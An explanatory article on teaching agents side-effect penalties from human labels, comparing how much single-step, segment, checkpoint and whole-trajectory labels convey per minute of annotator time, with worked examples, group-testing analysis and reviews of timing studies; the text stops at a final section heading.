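# Fine and coarse human labels for learning side-effect penalties: what they teach and what they cost

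## What is a side-effect penalty, and what do annotators label to teach it?

A side-effect penalty discourages an artificial agent, such as a household robot, from doing harm that its task reward doesn't account for. Designers can write the penalty by hand when they foresee the harm. Otherwise, annotators can teach the penalty by labelling some of the agent's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. They may label a single move or a run of a thousand moves, and the choice affects both what the agent learns and how long the labelling takes.

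Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A state describes the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following it. Planning algorithms and reinforcement learning (in which the agent improves its policy by trial and error) both search for a policy with the highest expected total reward.

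### The vase room

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), a robotics paper from Oregon State University, includes a simulation in which a robot has to cross a room as quickly as it can. The floor is a grid with vases on some squares, and some of those squares are carpeted. Each state records the robot's position, whether there is a vase and whether the floor is carpeted. Breaking a vase on carpet counts as mild harm, and breaking one on the hard floor counts as severe harm. The task reward only subtracts 1 for each move, so a robot that maximizes this reward will drive through any vase on the shortest path.

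The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and probably knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a negative reward for breaking it, but a room holds many things that nobody thinks of. The paper suggests that designers really want something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment."

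A negative side effect is an undesired effect of the agent's actions that its reward or model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines it broadly, as an event that occurs with some probability when the agent follows a given trajectory in a given environment. Most work on state labels, including that paper, deals with the narrower case where the harm appears immediately after one action in one state, such as a vase breaking. This case excludes gradual damage, such as a carpet that wears through after two hundred crossings. No single crossing does the damage, so an annotator who judges crossings one at a time could approve all of them.

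Side effects can be discouraged without human input. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising any change to the environment, because side effects tend to disrupt a status quo that people may have arranged to their liking. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that such penalties ignore what people want, so they may also punish good side effects. Learning a penalty function, which assigns penalties to states or state-action pairs, from human labels avoids that problem but requires people to supply the labels.

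### Two ways to use the penalty

Once the agent has a penalty function, the designer must combine it with the task reward. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = θ1 · R_task(s, a) + θ2 · R_penalty(s, a)

Here, s is a state and a is an action. R_penalty is zero for harmless actions and negative for harmful ones, and θ1 and θ2 are fixed weights that the designer tunes. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* uses this form with both weights set to 1 and penalties of 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm.

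Suppose the direct route across the room takes 8 moves and goes through a vase, while a detour takes 14. If the vase stands on the hard floor, the direct route scores −8 − 10 = −18 and the detour scores −14, so the robot takes the detour. If the vase stands on carpet, the direct route scores −8 − 5 = −13, so the robot breaks the vase. Any θ2 above 1.2 would make the robot take the detour in this case too, because the weighted penalty would exceed the 6 points lost to the extra moves. The weights therefore determine how many extra moves the robot will make to avoid breaking each vase.

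Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the task and the harm apart. The penalty function becomes a cost function C, with positive values for harm, and the agent solves a different problem:

maximise E[Σ γ^t · R_task(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t · C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b

E stands for the average over the trajectories the policy produces, t for the time step, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The threshold b is the most cost the designer will tolerate. If each broken vase has a cost of 1 and b is 0, the robot takes the detour however long it is. If b is 0.5 and γ is 1, the robot may break one vase in every other run, since the limit applies to the average.

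The weighted sum suits a designer who can say how many extra moves the robot should make to avoid breaking a vase. It also works when some harm is unavoidable, as in every version of the room in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*. A threshold of zero would rule out every policy there, whereas a weighted sum still steers the robot towards the less serious breakage. A constraint is more natural where people find it easier to set a limit on harm than a weight for it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, note that in safety-critical work a separate cost function is often preferred to the arduous job of modifying the reward. They set the threshold at zero in seven of their benchmark tasks and at 35 or 40 in four others.

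But knowing the right threshold can be as hard as knowing the right weight. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. The same deviation may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed penalty per second off the lane, with a fixed limit, will get one of these cases wrong.

Saisubramanian and colleagues reverse the constraint. They point out that task reward and harm may come in different units (minutes spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug), that weights are hard to tune, and that a weighted sum may give no guarantee about the task. Their agent puts the task first, then minimises harm among the policies that lose no more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an everyday example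 of slack: "I need to get there at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". In the vase room, where the fastest route takes 8 moves and the detour takes 14, that allows 9.6 moves, so the agent breaks the vase. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues delete every harmful action, solve the task again and take the difference, here 14 − 8 = 6 moves. They intend the method for harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical, which seems right, because an agent with too little slack will do harm to complete the task within the limit.

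### What the annotator sees

Granularity is how much behaviour one label covers. Suppose the robot takes the direct route over the hard floor, breaks the vase on its fifth move and reaches the far side on its eighth. Annotators could help it learn from this episode in any of these ways.

| Label | What the annotator sees | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature label | The word "vase", or a picture of one | May the robot change this? | No |
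| State label | The robot next to the vase, with an arrow pointing forward | Is this move acceptable? | No |
| Segment label | A clip of moves 4 to 6 | Does anything unacceptable happen in this clip? | Yes |
| Checkpoint label | The run up to move 4, then the run up to move 8 | Has a violation happened yet? | Not by move 4; yes by move 8 |
| Trajectory verdict | All 8 moves | Do you accept or reject this run? | Reject |
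| Comparison of two trajectories | The 8-move run beside the 14-move detour | Which run is better? | The detour |

Annotators can label features without seeing any behaviour. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that must reach a switch in a room with doors, boxes and a carpet that it could dirty. The robot knows that it may change some features and must never change others, and it treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the user permits the change. Each answer then applies wherever the feature occurs. But a yes or no about vases cannot express that a vase on carpet matters less than one on the hard floor, unless the question asks about the vase and the surface together.

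A state label is a person's judgment of one state, or of one action in one state. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* includes formats in which a person approves an action, corrects it, chooses the safer of two actions, or demonstrates a safe action for the robot to compare with its own. After a correction, the robot assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable. After a choice between two actions, it assumes that the rejected one is unacceptable, even if both were harmless. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that people may struggle to approve an action in isolation, because one action shows little about where the robot is heading.

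A segment label is one judgment on a run of consecutive steps. Chirra and colleagues show the annotator the whole trajectory, cut it into segments of equal length and ask about each. The annotator must mark a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to apply it more consistently than a count of unsafe states or the annotator's own discretion. A segment can be as short as a single step, which makes its label a state label, or as long as a whole episode. They used single steps where the agent touched small obstacles only briefly, and also in a driving simulator, where the untrained policy drove so badly that annotators would have had to mark every long segment unsafe.

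Checkpoint labels resemble segment labels but always cover the run from its beginning. Low and colleagues ask whether a violation has occurred by a given step, and assume that later actions cannot undo one. If the run is clean up to step 20 and in violation by step 40, the first violation happened from step 21 to step 40. The two kinds of label can differ after the vase breaks. A clip of moves 6 to 8 contains no new breakage, so under Chirra and colleagues' rule an annotator who objects only to the act of breaking would mark it safe, but every checkpoint after move 5 would still be labeled a violation.

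A trajectory verdict is a single accept-or-reject judgment on a whole run, and its meaning depends on the rule the annotator follows. If one harmful step is enough for rejection, acceptance means that every step was harmless. Low and colleagues also consider a rule under which the annotator rejects a run only when the accumulated harm exceeds some tolerance, so an accepted run may still contain a few harmful steps. Under both rules, the learner has to work out which steps led to a rejection, a problem known as credit assignment.

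Comparisons are weaker in that they do not show whether either run was acceptable, since the preferred run may be the better of two bad ones. Annotators may also prefer a run because it was faster, unless they are told to judge only harm.

Labels can also differ in how detailed the answer is, whatever their granularity. Every label in the table has a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two options, but an annotator could also grade the harm from one move or a whole run as none, mild or severe. Binary answers need a cut-off. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish a strict annotator, who rejects every move that does harm, from a lenient one, who rejects only severe harm. A robot trained on the strict annotator's labels has no reason to prefer breaking a vase on carpet to breaking one on the hard floor, while one trained on the lenient annotator's labels is free to break every vase on carpet.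 Chirra and colleagues nevertheless favour binary answers, which they consider more intuitive, and cite earlier evidence that people give less consistent feedback when asked for numbers.

### Effort and budget

Annotator effort is the work a person does to give a label, and researchers can measure it in seconds, rated workload or money. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* assigns each feedback format a number representing the person's time or cognitive effort, and a probability that the person will answer at all. A feedback budget is the total effort or number of queries that a project allows for labelling.

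Most papers count queries because that is easy. Saisubramanian and colleagues define the budget for human feedback as the maximum number of queries or the number of answers received, which differ when people ignore some queries. Neither number measures the time people spend. In the Oregon State study, an approval meant watching one simulated action and selecting "yes" or "no", while a correction could mean taking hold of a robot arm and moving it to a safe position, yet each counts as one query. A single query can also contain several judgments. In Zhang and colleagues' room example, the robot may ask about a fixed number of features at once, and they want to limit the complexity of queries as well as their number. In the later paper *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to keep the number of potential side effects the agent asks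 about low.

The number of queries is a poorer measure of annotator time when labels differ in granularity. A verdict on a run of 1,000 steps is one query, but the annotator may have to watch all 1,000 steps to give it. Labelling ten segments of the same run takes ten queries, but if the annotator has already watched the whole run, as in Chirra and colleagues' procedure, each extra label may add only a few seconds. Dividing what the agent learned by the number of queries would then treat the segment labels as ten times as much work as the verdict, even though the two may take nearly the same time. Query counts are more useful for comparing two methods when annotators answer the same question about runs of the same length. On one simulated car task, for example, Low and colleagues used about 4,000 labelled trajectories where a simple baseline used 12,000. The ratio of human time is probably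 similar, provided that a trajectory takes equally long to label under both methods.

Low and colleagues labelled those trajectories using the simulator's true cost rather than human judgments, except in a small study where a person judged 100 trajectories per training run. Chirra and colleagues used a script for all their labels. Because simulated labelling takes no human time, these results show how many labels were used but not how long people would take to provide them.

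## How much can one label tell the learner for each minute of work?

Counting queries gives a verdict on 1,000 steps the same weight as a label on one step. A better unit is the bit from information theory, which is the amount a learner gains from a yes-or-no answer when it had assigned both answers equal probability. Dividing bits by the annotator's time gives a rate that designers can use to compare labels of any granularity.

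### Entropy

Before the annotator answers, the learner can predict the answer with some confidence. Let p be the probability it gives to "unacceptable". The entropy of the predicted answer is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1, and zero when the learner is certain.

Information gain is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the truth. It equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy the answer would still have for someone who knew the truth. An annotator who never makes mistakes rejects every harmful move and approves every harmless one, so someone who knew the truth could predict every answer, and the second term is zero. A noise-free answer therefore conveys exactly h(p) bits. If the learner can already predict the answer, the question wastes the annotator's time, however much behaviour it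 covers.

### One step, a hundred steps, a thousand steps

Suppose each step of a trajectory is harmful with probability q = 0.01, independently of the others, and the annotator rejects a trajectory if any step is harmful. A label on a randomly chosen step then carries h(0.01) = 0.081 bits, because the answer is nearly always "acceptable".

If each step independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, a run of L steps is free of harm with probability 0.99^L. For 100 steps this is 0.366, so one yes-or-no label for the whole run provides h(0.634) = 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit. Labelling all 100 steps separately provides 100 × h(0.01) = 100 × 0.081 = 8.1 bits, since the entropies of independent labels add up.

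Longer runs soon become uninformative. At 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 is free of harm, so the learner can predict a rejection with near certainty, and the verdict carries about 0.0007 bits. The verdict is most informative when the annotator accepts half the runs, which happens at about 69 steps (0.99^L = 0.5).

That length depends on how often the agent does harm. It is about 7 steps if one step in ten is harmful and about 693 if one in a thousand is. Annotators should therefore judge longer segments when the agent is safer. Chirra and colleagues, however, suggest shorter segments when episodes are long and violations sparse, because shorter segments make it easier to work out which states led to a rejection.

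The times here are illustrative assumptions, and real annotators' times may be quite different. If a state label takes 2 seconds, it conveys 0.040 bits per second, or 2.4 bits per minute. A 100-step verdict conveys more per minute than that only if it takes less than about 23 seconds (0.95 ÷ 0.040). A 1,000-step verdict would have to take less than a fiftieth of a second to match the state label's rate.

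Watching the video also takes time. Suppose the first step still takes 2 seconds, including the time to answer, and each further step adds 0.1 seconds of video.

| Steps covered | Runs accepted | Bits per label | Assumed time | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.081 | 2.0 s | 2.4 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.68 | 3.9 s | 10.5 |
| 69 | 50% | 1.00 | 8.8 s | 6.8 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.95 | 11.9 s | 4.8 |
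| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 | 101.9 s | 0.0004 |

With these times, a label gives the most information per minute of work when it covers about 20 steps, far fewer than 69. Going from 20 steps to 69 adds only 0.32 bits per label and takes another 4.9 seconds. If the annotator needs more than about 0.22 seconds for each additional step, the 100-step verdict gives less information per minute than single-step labels.

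The weakest assumption in this calculation is that harmful steps occur independently. Harm often comes in bursts, since a robot that has driven onto a rug usually stays there for several moves. Suppose that bursts last ten steps and that a new one begins at any given step with probability 0.001. About 1% of steps are still harmful, but now 37% of 1,000-step runs contain no burst, and a verdict on a whole run carries 0.95 bits instead of 0.0007. Labels on neighbouring steps mostly repeat the same information, so a hundred of them carry less than 8.1 bits.

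An annotator can also convey more than one bit if the question allows more than two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes categorical scores for whole trajectories, partly because they are more expressive than binary ones. If half the harmful steps are mild and half are severe, and the annotator reports the worst harm in a 100-step run as none, mild or severe, the answer carries 1.55 bits, up from 0.95 with a yes-or-no label. For a single step, the information rises only from 0.081 to 0.091 bits, because the answer is still nearly always "none".

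### Group testing and bisection

Group testing is the study of how to find a few defective items by testing many at once. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, traces it to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman, who noted that pooling blood samples could greatly reduce the number of syphilis tests. A pooled test is positive if at least one sample in the pool is infected. Similarly, a verdict that rejects a run for any harmful step is a pooled test of the run's steps.

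The simplest scheme tests pools first and then tests each member of the positive pools. For the 100 steps above, the annotator could judge ten segments of ten steps and then label every step in the segments they rejected. Each segment has a 9.6% chance of containing harm, so on average the annotator gives 10 verdicts and about 9.6 state labels, roughly 20 answers instead of 100. With the assumed times, this takes about 48 seconds instead of 200. The 100 steps have 8.1 bits of entropy, so any scheme of yes-or-no questions needs at least 8.1 answers on average to label them all correctly.

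Choosing each test based on earlier results helps to approach that floor. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) proves that noiseless adaptive tests can yield close to 1 bit each when there are many items and only a vanishing fraction are defective. A project that sends annotators one large batch has to fix all its tests beforehand. *Adaptive group testing as channel coding with feedback* (2012) reports that finding K defective items among N without error takes on the order of K log N adaptive tests, but at least on the order of K² log N / log K tests when all are fixed beforehand.

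Bisection is the adaptive method for a single defective item. *Density-based group testing* (2012) notes that it needs log₂ n questions, rounded up, to find the item among n, and that no method has a better worst case. Checkpoint labels suit bisection well. To find the first harmful step in a run of 100, the learner asks whether a violation has occurred by step 50, then by step 25 if it has or step 75 if it hasn't, and keeps halving the range. Seven labels are enough, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities and there are only 101 here (any of the 100 steps, or no violation). The method doesn't show whether any later steps were harmful.

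An annotator who watches a whole run sees where the harm happens, and can convey more by marking that step than by only rejecting the run. If the first harmful step is equally likely to be any of the 100, marking it conveys log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. With q = 0.01, the average is 5.1 bits per run, including runs with no harm to mark, compared with 0.95 for the verdict alone. Even if marking takes 2 seconds longer than giving a verdict, that comes to about 22 bits per minute, twice the best rate in the table.

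Bisection makes more sense when nobody has watched the run. A broken vase stays broken, so a still picture from step 50 shows whether it broke by then, and seven pictures at 2 seconds each take 14 seconds. If the harm leaves no trace, as when a robot passes too close to a child, the annotator needs the video. After watching the first 50 steps, they would already know whether the harm happened in those steps, and when.

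Pooling is less attractive for trajectories than for blood samples. A laboratory can choose which samples to mix, whereas a segment contains whatever consecutive steps the agent took. A longer segment also takes longer to watch, while a larger pool of blood samples still needs only one test.

Annotators also make mistakes. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) focuses on symmetric noise, where a test gives the wrong result with the same probability whichever answer is correct. With a 5% error rate, the state label drops from 0.081 bits to 0.037 and the 100-step verdict from 0.95 to 0.67. The state label loses proportionally more because a report of harm is now more likely to be wrong than right. The verdict's break-even time rises from 23 seconds to about 36. These figures assume that both labels have the same error rate, but a person watching 100 steps may well miss a brief violation that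 they would notice in a single picture.

### Bits about steps and bits about the penalty

The bits counted so far measure what the learner finds out about particular steps in particular runs. A penalty function has to apply to future runs, and a label can be informative about a step without adding anything to the penalty function. Suppose a robot drives past the same vase a hundred times in the same way. The first label shows whether this is acceptable, and the other 99 add nothing if the annotator is consistent. The estimate of 8.1 bits for 100 labelled steps assumed that each step's label was independent of the others.

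Suppose that a room contains eight features, such as a vase, a rug and a door, and that exactly one of them is harmful to touch. Each is equally likely to be the harmful one, so the learner's uncertainty about the penalty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The robot first makes a run that touches only features 1 to 4. If the annotator rejects the run, the harmful feature is among those four, and if they accept the run, it is among the other four. A second run touches two of the four remaining candidates, and a third touches one of the remaining two. Each verdict conveys a full bit about the penalty, so three verdicts identify the harmful feature.

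Asking about one feature at a time can take seven questions, but the learner needs 4.4 on average because it can stop as soon as it finds the harmful feature. The first answer gives only h(1/8) = 0.54 bits, because "harmless" is the likely reply.

But fewer questions don't always take less time. At an assumed 2 seconds per feature label, single questions take 8.75 seconds on average and 14 seconds at worst. Three verdicts are faster than that average only if each takes less than about 2.9 seconds, which leaves little time to watch a robot touch four things. Verdicts compare better as the number of features grows. With 1,024 features, bisection takes ten verdicts, compared with an average of about 512 single questions.

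The advantage also disappears if harm is common. Suppose instead that each of the eight features has an independent 50% chance of being harmful. The learner then needs 8 bits. Each feature label supplies one, so eight labels are enough, and no yes-or-no scheme can succeed with fewer. A verdict on a run that touches all eight features would supply only 0.037 bits, because the annotator would accept only one such run in 256.

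The runs being judged also have to be well chosen, and the robot may not be able to produce the ones it needs. If the only way to the vase crosses the rug, every run that touches the vase also touches the rug. However many of these runs are rejected, the learner cannot tell from the rejections that the vase is the harmful one, but it can learn this from one feature label.

### Learning from a score for the whole run

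Research on trajectory feedback studies how many runs a learner needs when it gets one signal per run instead of one per step. The number depends heavily on the kind of signal. In one line of work, the signal is a score equal to the sum of the rewards in the run, sometimes with noise, and in another it is a yes-or-no answer. The proofs give the amount of feedback needed in episodes or trajectories, not in minutes of human work.

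*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies summed rewards. After each episode, the learner sees a noisy total and a list of the states and actions it visited. It counts how often each state-action pair occurred and uses least squares to find the rewards that best fit the totals. In the vase room, suppose that each run is labelled only with its total harm. One run breaks two vases on carpet and one on the hard floor, for a total of 20, and another breaks one of each, for a total of 15. The first run broke one more vase on carpet, so breaking a vase there does 5 units of harm, and breaking one on the hard floor does 10.

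Efroni and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their best bound grows as SAH√K, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner already knows the transition function. They cite a rate of √(SAHT) for ordinary reinforcement learning, which equals H√(SAK) because the total number of steps, T, is KH. The bound for totals is larger by a factor of √(SA), or 20 in a room with 100 states and 4 actions. This compares only guarantees, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better one exists for totals. The algorithm behind their best bound is also computationally hard, and the practical version has a weaker guarantee.

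The paper warns that a person may refuse to score every action because of the "Sisyphean nature of this task", or may become more negative about a product as the number of questions grows. Its mathematics doesn't account for either effect.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that totals are no harder to learn from than step-by-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the length of the run, even when the learner has only a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot try new actions. The result assumes that rewards are deterministic and summed over the run, that the true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers, and that the recordings cover the relevant behaviour. The paper measures coverage by how much more often a policy takes an action in a state than the recorded runs do, using the state and action where that ratio is largest.

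The proof shows that, in situations that occur often in the recordings, a learner's errors about separate harms cannot stay hidden by cancelling out in the totals. Suppose a learner overestimates the harm of breaking a vase by 5 and underestimates the harm of damaging a rug by 5. It will still predict the right total for every run that does one of each. But suppose also that many runs pass through the same doorway, some after breaking a vase and some not. What happens beyond the doorway depends only on the state there, so both kinds of run will damage rugs at the same rate. Some runs will then break a vase but damage no rug, or damage a rug but break no vase, and the learner will predict the wrong totals for them.

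Polynomial factors can still mean a lot of annotation. The error bound of Jia and colleagues implies that the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows as H³, which is a million when H is 100. This is an upper bound, so the real requirement may be much lower.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a more exact figure. They also use recorded runs and summed rewards, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. To get within ε of the best policy, a learner with one score per run needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, where H is the number of steps in a run. For rewards on every step, they cite a lower bound of H³/ε². These figures differ by a factor of H, or 100 for runs of 100 steps. The true difference could be smaller, because a learner with rewards on every step may need more trajectories than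 the lower bound.

The difference disappears if we count labels instead of trajectories, because labelling every step of H³/ε² trajectories takes H⁴/ε² labels, the same order as the number of scores. With the times assumed earlier, however, step labels are about six times faster to collect, since labelling every step of one 100-step run takes 200 seconds and scoring 100 such runs takes 1,190 seconds. This comparison is rough, because the bounds leave out constant factors and an annotator would probably need extra time to add up the harm in a run.

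### Learning from yes-or-no verdicts

A total stays informative as runs get longer, but a yes-or-no verdict may not. With q = 0.01, an exact count of the harmful steps carries about 1.9 bits for a 100-step run and 3.7 bits for a 1,000-step run, while the information in the verdict falls from 0.95 bits to 0.0007 bits.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, find the same contrast in regret. They divide each episode into m equal segments and give the learner one signal for each. If the signal is the sum of rewards, increasing m barely helps. If it is a thumbs up or thumbs down, the regret bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. For H = 100 and r_max = 0.1, this factor is about 148 with one segment and 1.6 with ten. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly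 this size.

Their thumbs up differs from an any-violation verdict because its probability rises smoothly with the segment's total reward, so good steps can make up for bad ones. But their explanation matches the one from entropy. When a segment's total is far above or below zero, the answer is nearly always the same, so the learner can hardly tell a good action from a bad one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend these results to large state spaces in which rewards depend on known features. They also let the learner use those features to choose where to cut each trajectory, and find that equal segments give the best guarantee.

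One thumbs up or down per episode can be enough for a learner to improve. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the labels follow a parametric model with parameters unknown to the learner. Under that assumption, its algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

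Any-violation verdicts can be far worse. Ren and Xie study an "all-success" outcome, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the learner must maximise the chance of a 1. They prove that the number of recorded runs a learner needs may grow as 2^H, even if the environment is deterministic and the runs cover every relevant action well.

In a hypothetical corridor of 20 doors, each door has two handles, one of which breaks something. If the recorded robot chose handles at random, about one run in a million is free of damage, and every other run gets the same rejection. Ren and Xie's bound implies that a learner needs at least 2^18 = 262,144 verdicts to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8. At the assumed 3.9 seconds per 20-step run, watching them would take about 284 hours. With state labels, a single run is enough, because either approving or rejecting the chosen handle identifies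 the safe one at that door. That takes 20 labels, or 40 seconds.

The corridor is an extreme case because half of all actions do damage. Side effects are usually rarer. At q = 0.01, more than a third of 100-step runs would be clean. Ren and Xie account for such differences with a coefficient that is large when different step rewards produce nearly the same outcomes. They prove that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough if the outcome rule has a suitable mathematical form and both this coefficient and a related one for planning are small.

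Letting the learner choose its own runs does not always solve the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learners that explore and see only trajectory-level rewards, but proves that learning from such feedback can take exponentially more runs than learning from step-by-step feedback. In the corridor, a robot that receives only verdicts has to guess the whole combination of handles, wherever it starts. If the annotator also marks the first breakage, the robot can keep the handles that worked and switch the one that failed. Each run then settles at least one door, so 20 runs are enough, and labeling them takes the annotator about two minutes at the assumed times.

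## How much time and effort do different labels take when people are measured?

The 2 seconds for a state label and 0.1 seconds for each further step were assumptions. Researchers have timed people comparing clips of simulated robots, drawing curves over video, typing advice for a robot arm and clicking on objects in photographs. None of these studies timed people labelling side effects, although participants in the Oregon State robot-arm study did rate the workload of several kinds of feedback. The timings help show how annotator time changes with the granularity of the label, but not how long it takes to label a side effect such as a broken vase.

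### Short clips and single frames

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's comparisons of two video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. Contractors, who gave most of the answers, read a one- or two-sentence task description, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. Each experiment with human answers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. For the games, the paper estimates that 5,000 labels took roughly 5 hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

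People compared short clips nearly as fast as single frames, and the learner learned much more from the clips. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed a while to understand the situation in even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in this range, since cutting them further would have saved little time.

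The published learning curves for single frames come from 700 simulated labels per robot task, so they show what can be learned from a frame but not how long a person needs to judge it. The result may also be less favourable to clips when annotators judge harm. A still picture of a running robot doesn't show its speed, but a picture of a robot next to a vase, with an arrow pointing forward, may show everything the annotator needs.

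Whole trajectories take much longer to compare than clips. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies that used whole trajectories, in less than ten times as much human time. This implies that each whole-trajectory comparison took more than ten times as long as a clip comparison. The earlier studies used much simpler tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

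### Fixed costs

Loading a clip, reading the question and working out what is happening take a fixed amount of time, regardless of the clip's length. Suppose the first step takes 5 seconds instead of 2 because the annotator has to find the robot and the vases. If 1% of steps are harmful and each further step still takes 0.1 seconds, the clip length that gives the most information per minute rises from about 20 steps to about 32. The information from single-step labels falls from 2.4 bits per minute to 1.0.

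Neighbouring frames also take less time and effort to label than scattered states, because people have to understand a scene before they can judge it. Someone who has just judged move 4 already knows where the vases are when they judge move 5, but they have to find them again in a state from another run.

Annotators may need time to prepare before they give any labels. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, recruited about 100 paid crowdworkers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics, and gave them five worked examples for each task. They also asked annotators of the Atari games to play for at least ten minutes first. At 4 seconds per comparison, an annotator could give 150 answers in ten minutes. That preparation adds little to the time needed for 2,000 answers, but it takes three times as long as giving 50.

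Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons for most tasks, using clips of 40 to 200 steps. The minimum viewing time can be estimated from their frame rates. A 200-step clip of a walking robot lasts 4 seconds at 50 frames per second, so watching 2,000 pairs side by side takes at least 2.2 hours. A 50-step driving clip has a quarter as many steps but lasts nearly as long, 3.3 seconds, because it runs at 15 frames per second. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to annotator time when tasks run at different speeds.

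### Drawing a curve over the video

An annotator can label every step of a run in one pass. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) built an interface for this in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. A person moves through a video of a robot arm and draws a curve showing the arm's progress towards a goal, such as stacking a green object on a red one, while the interface shows the frame at the cursor.

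One annotator can label hundreds of frames per minute this way. At 200 frames per minute, each frame takes 0.3 seconds and a full 200-step episode takes one minute. Labeling each frame separately, at 2 seconds per label, would take nearly seven minutes. But the 200 labels aren't independent, because progress usually changes gradually.

Annotators largely agreed on which moments in an episode were better, but their curves often differed in scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of frames within an episode. If a person drew one frame more than 0.2 higher than another on a 0-to-1 scale, the model was trained to rank them in the same order. The interface also had a marked band for frames where the robot had reached its goal, and the model learned to separate these from the rest. A curve for harm would need a similar band to show which moments were unacceptable.

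Cabi and colleagues expect sketching to be hard for tasks where speed matters or where movements repeat, as in walking. Sudden harm may also be hard to sketch. For example, a vase breaks within a frame or two, so someone moving quickly through the video could easily draw the jump too late.

Marking single moments may be a better fit. The Uni-RLHF platform lets annotators use keypoint labels to mark important moments in a clip, such as a turn in a maze. In two maze tasks, Yuan and colleagues trained a model to predict these moments and gave its predictions to the agent as subgoals. The agent's average score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in one maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the other, though scores varied widely over the three training runs. Annotators marked progress rather than harm, and the scores don't measure how long the marking took.

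### Typing advice or comparing two runs

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) timed ten people teaching a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting obstacles such as a pan on the stove. For 20 queries, each person watched two trajectories and chose the better one. For another 20, they watched one trajectory and typed a comment, such as "move farther from the stove". Half the participants began with each method.

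Typed comments took 11.3% less time per query on average than comparisons, including the typing. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to people watching only one trajectory and no longer having to choose between two that were almost equally good. Nine of the ten participants called comments time-efficient, while only one said this of comparisons. However, more participants found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for comments).

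Comments can also carry more information. The training sentences were about three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. A comment that names one feature and a direction has six possible meanings and can convey up to 2.6 bits, while a choice between two trajectories conveys at most 1 bit. Per second of human time, the upper limit is about 2.9 times as high for comments as for choices.

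However, the 11.3% does not include preparation. Hirota and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, many of the sentences written with the help of a language model, to teach the system how sentences relate to movements. They also had to choose the three features beforehand, which is a serious limitation for side effects that designers did not foresee. For example, the robot may not understand a comment about a vase if the training data included no vases.

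### Clicking on photographs

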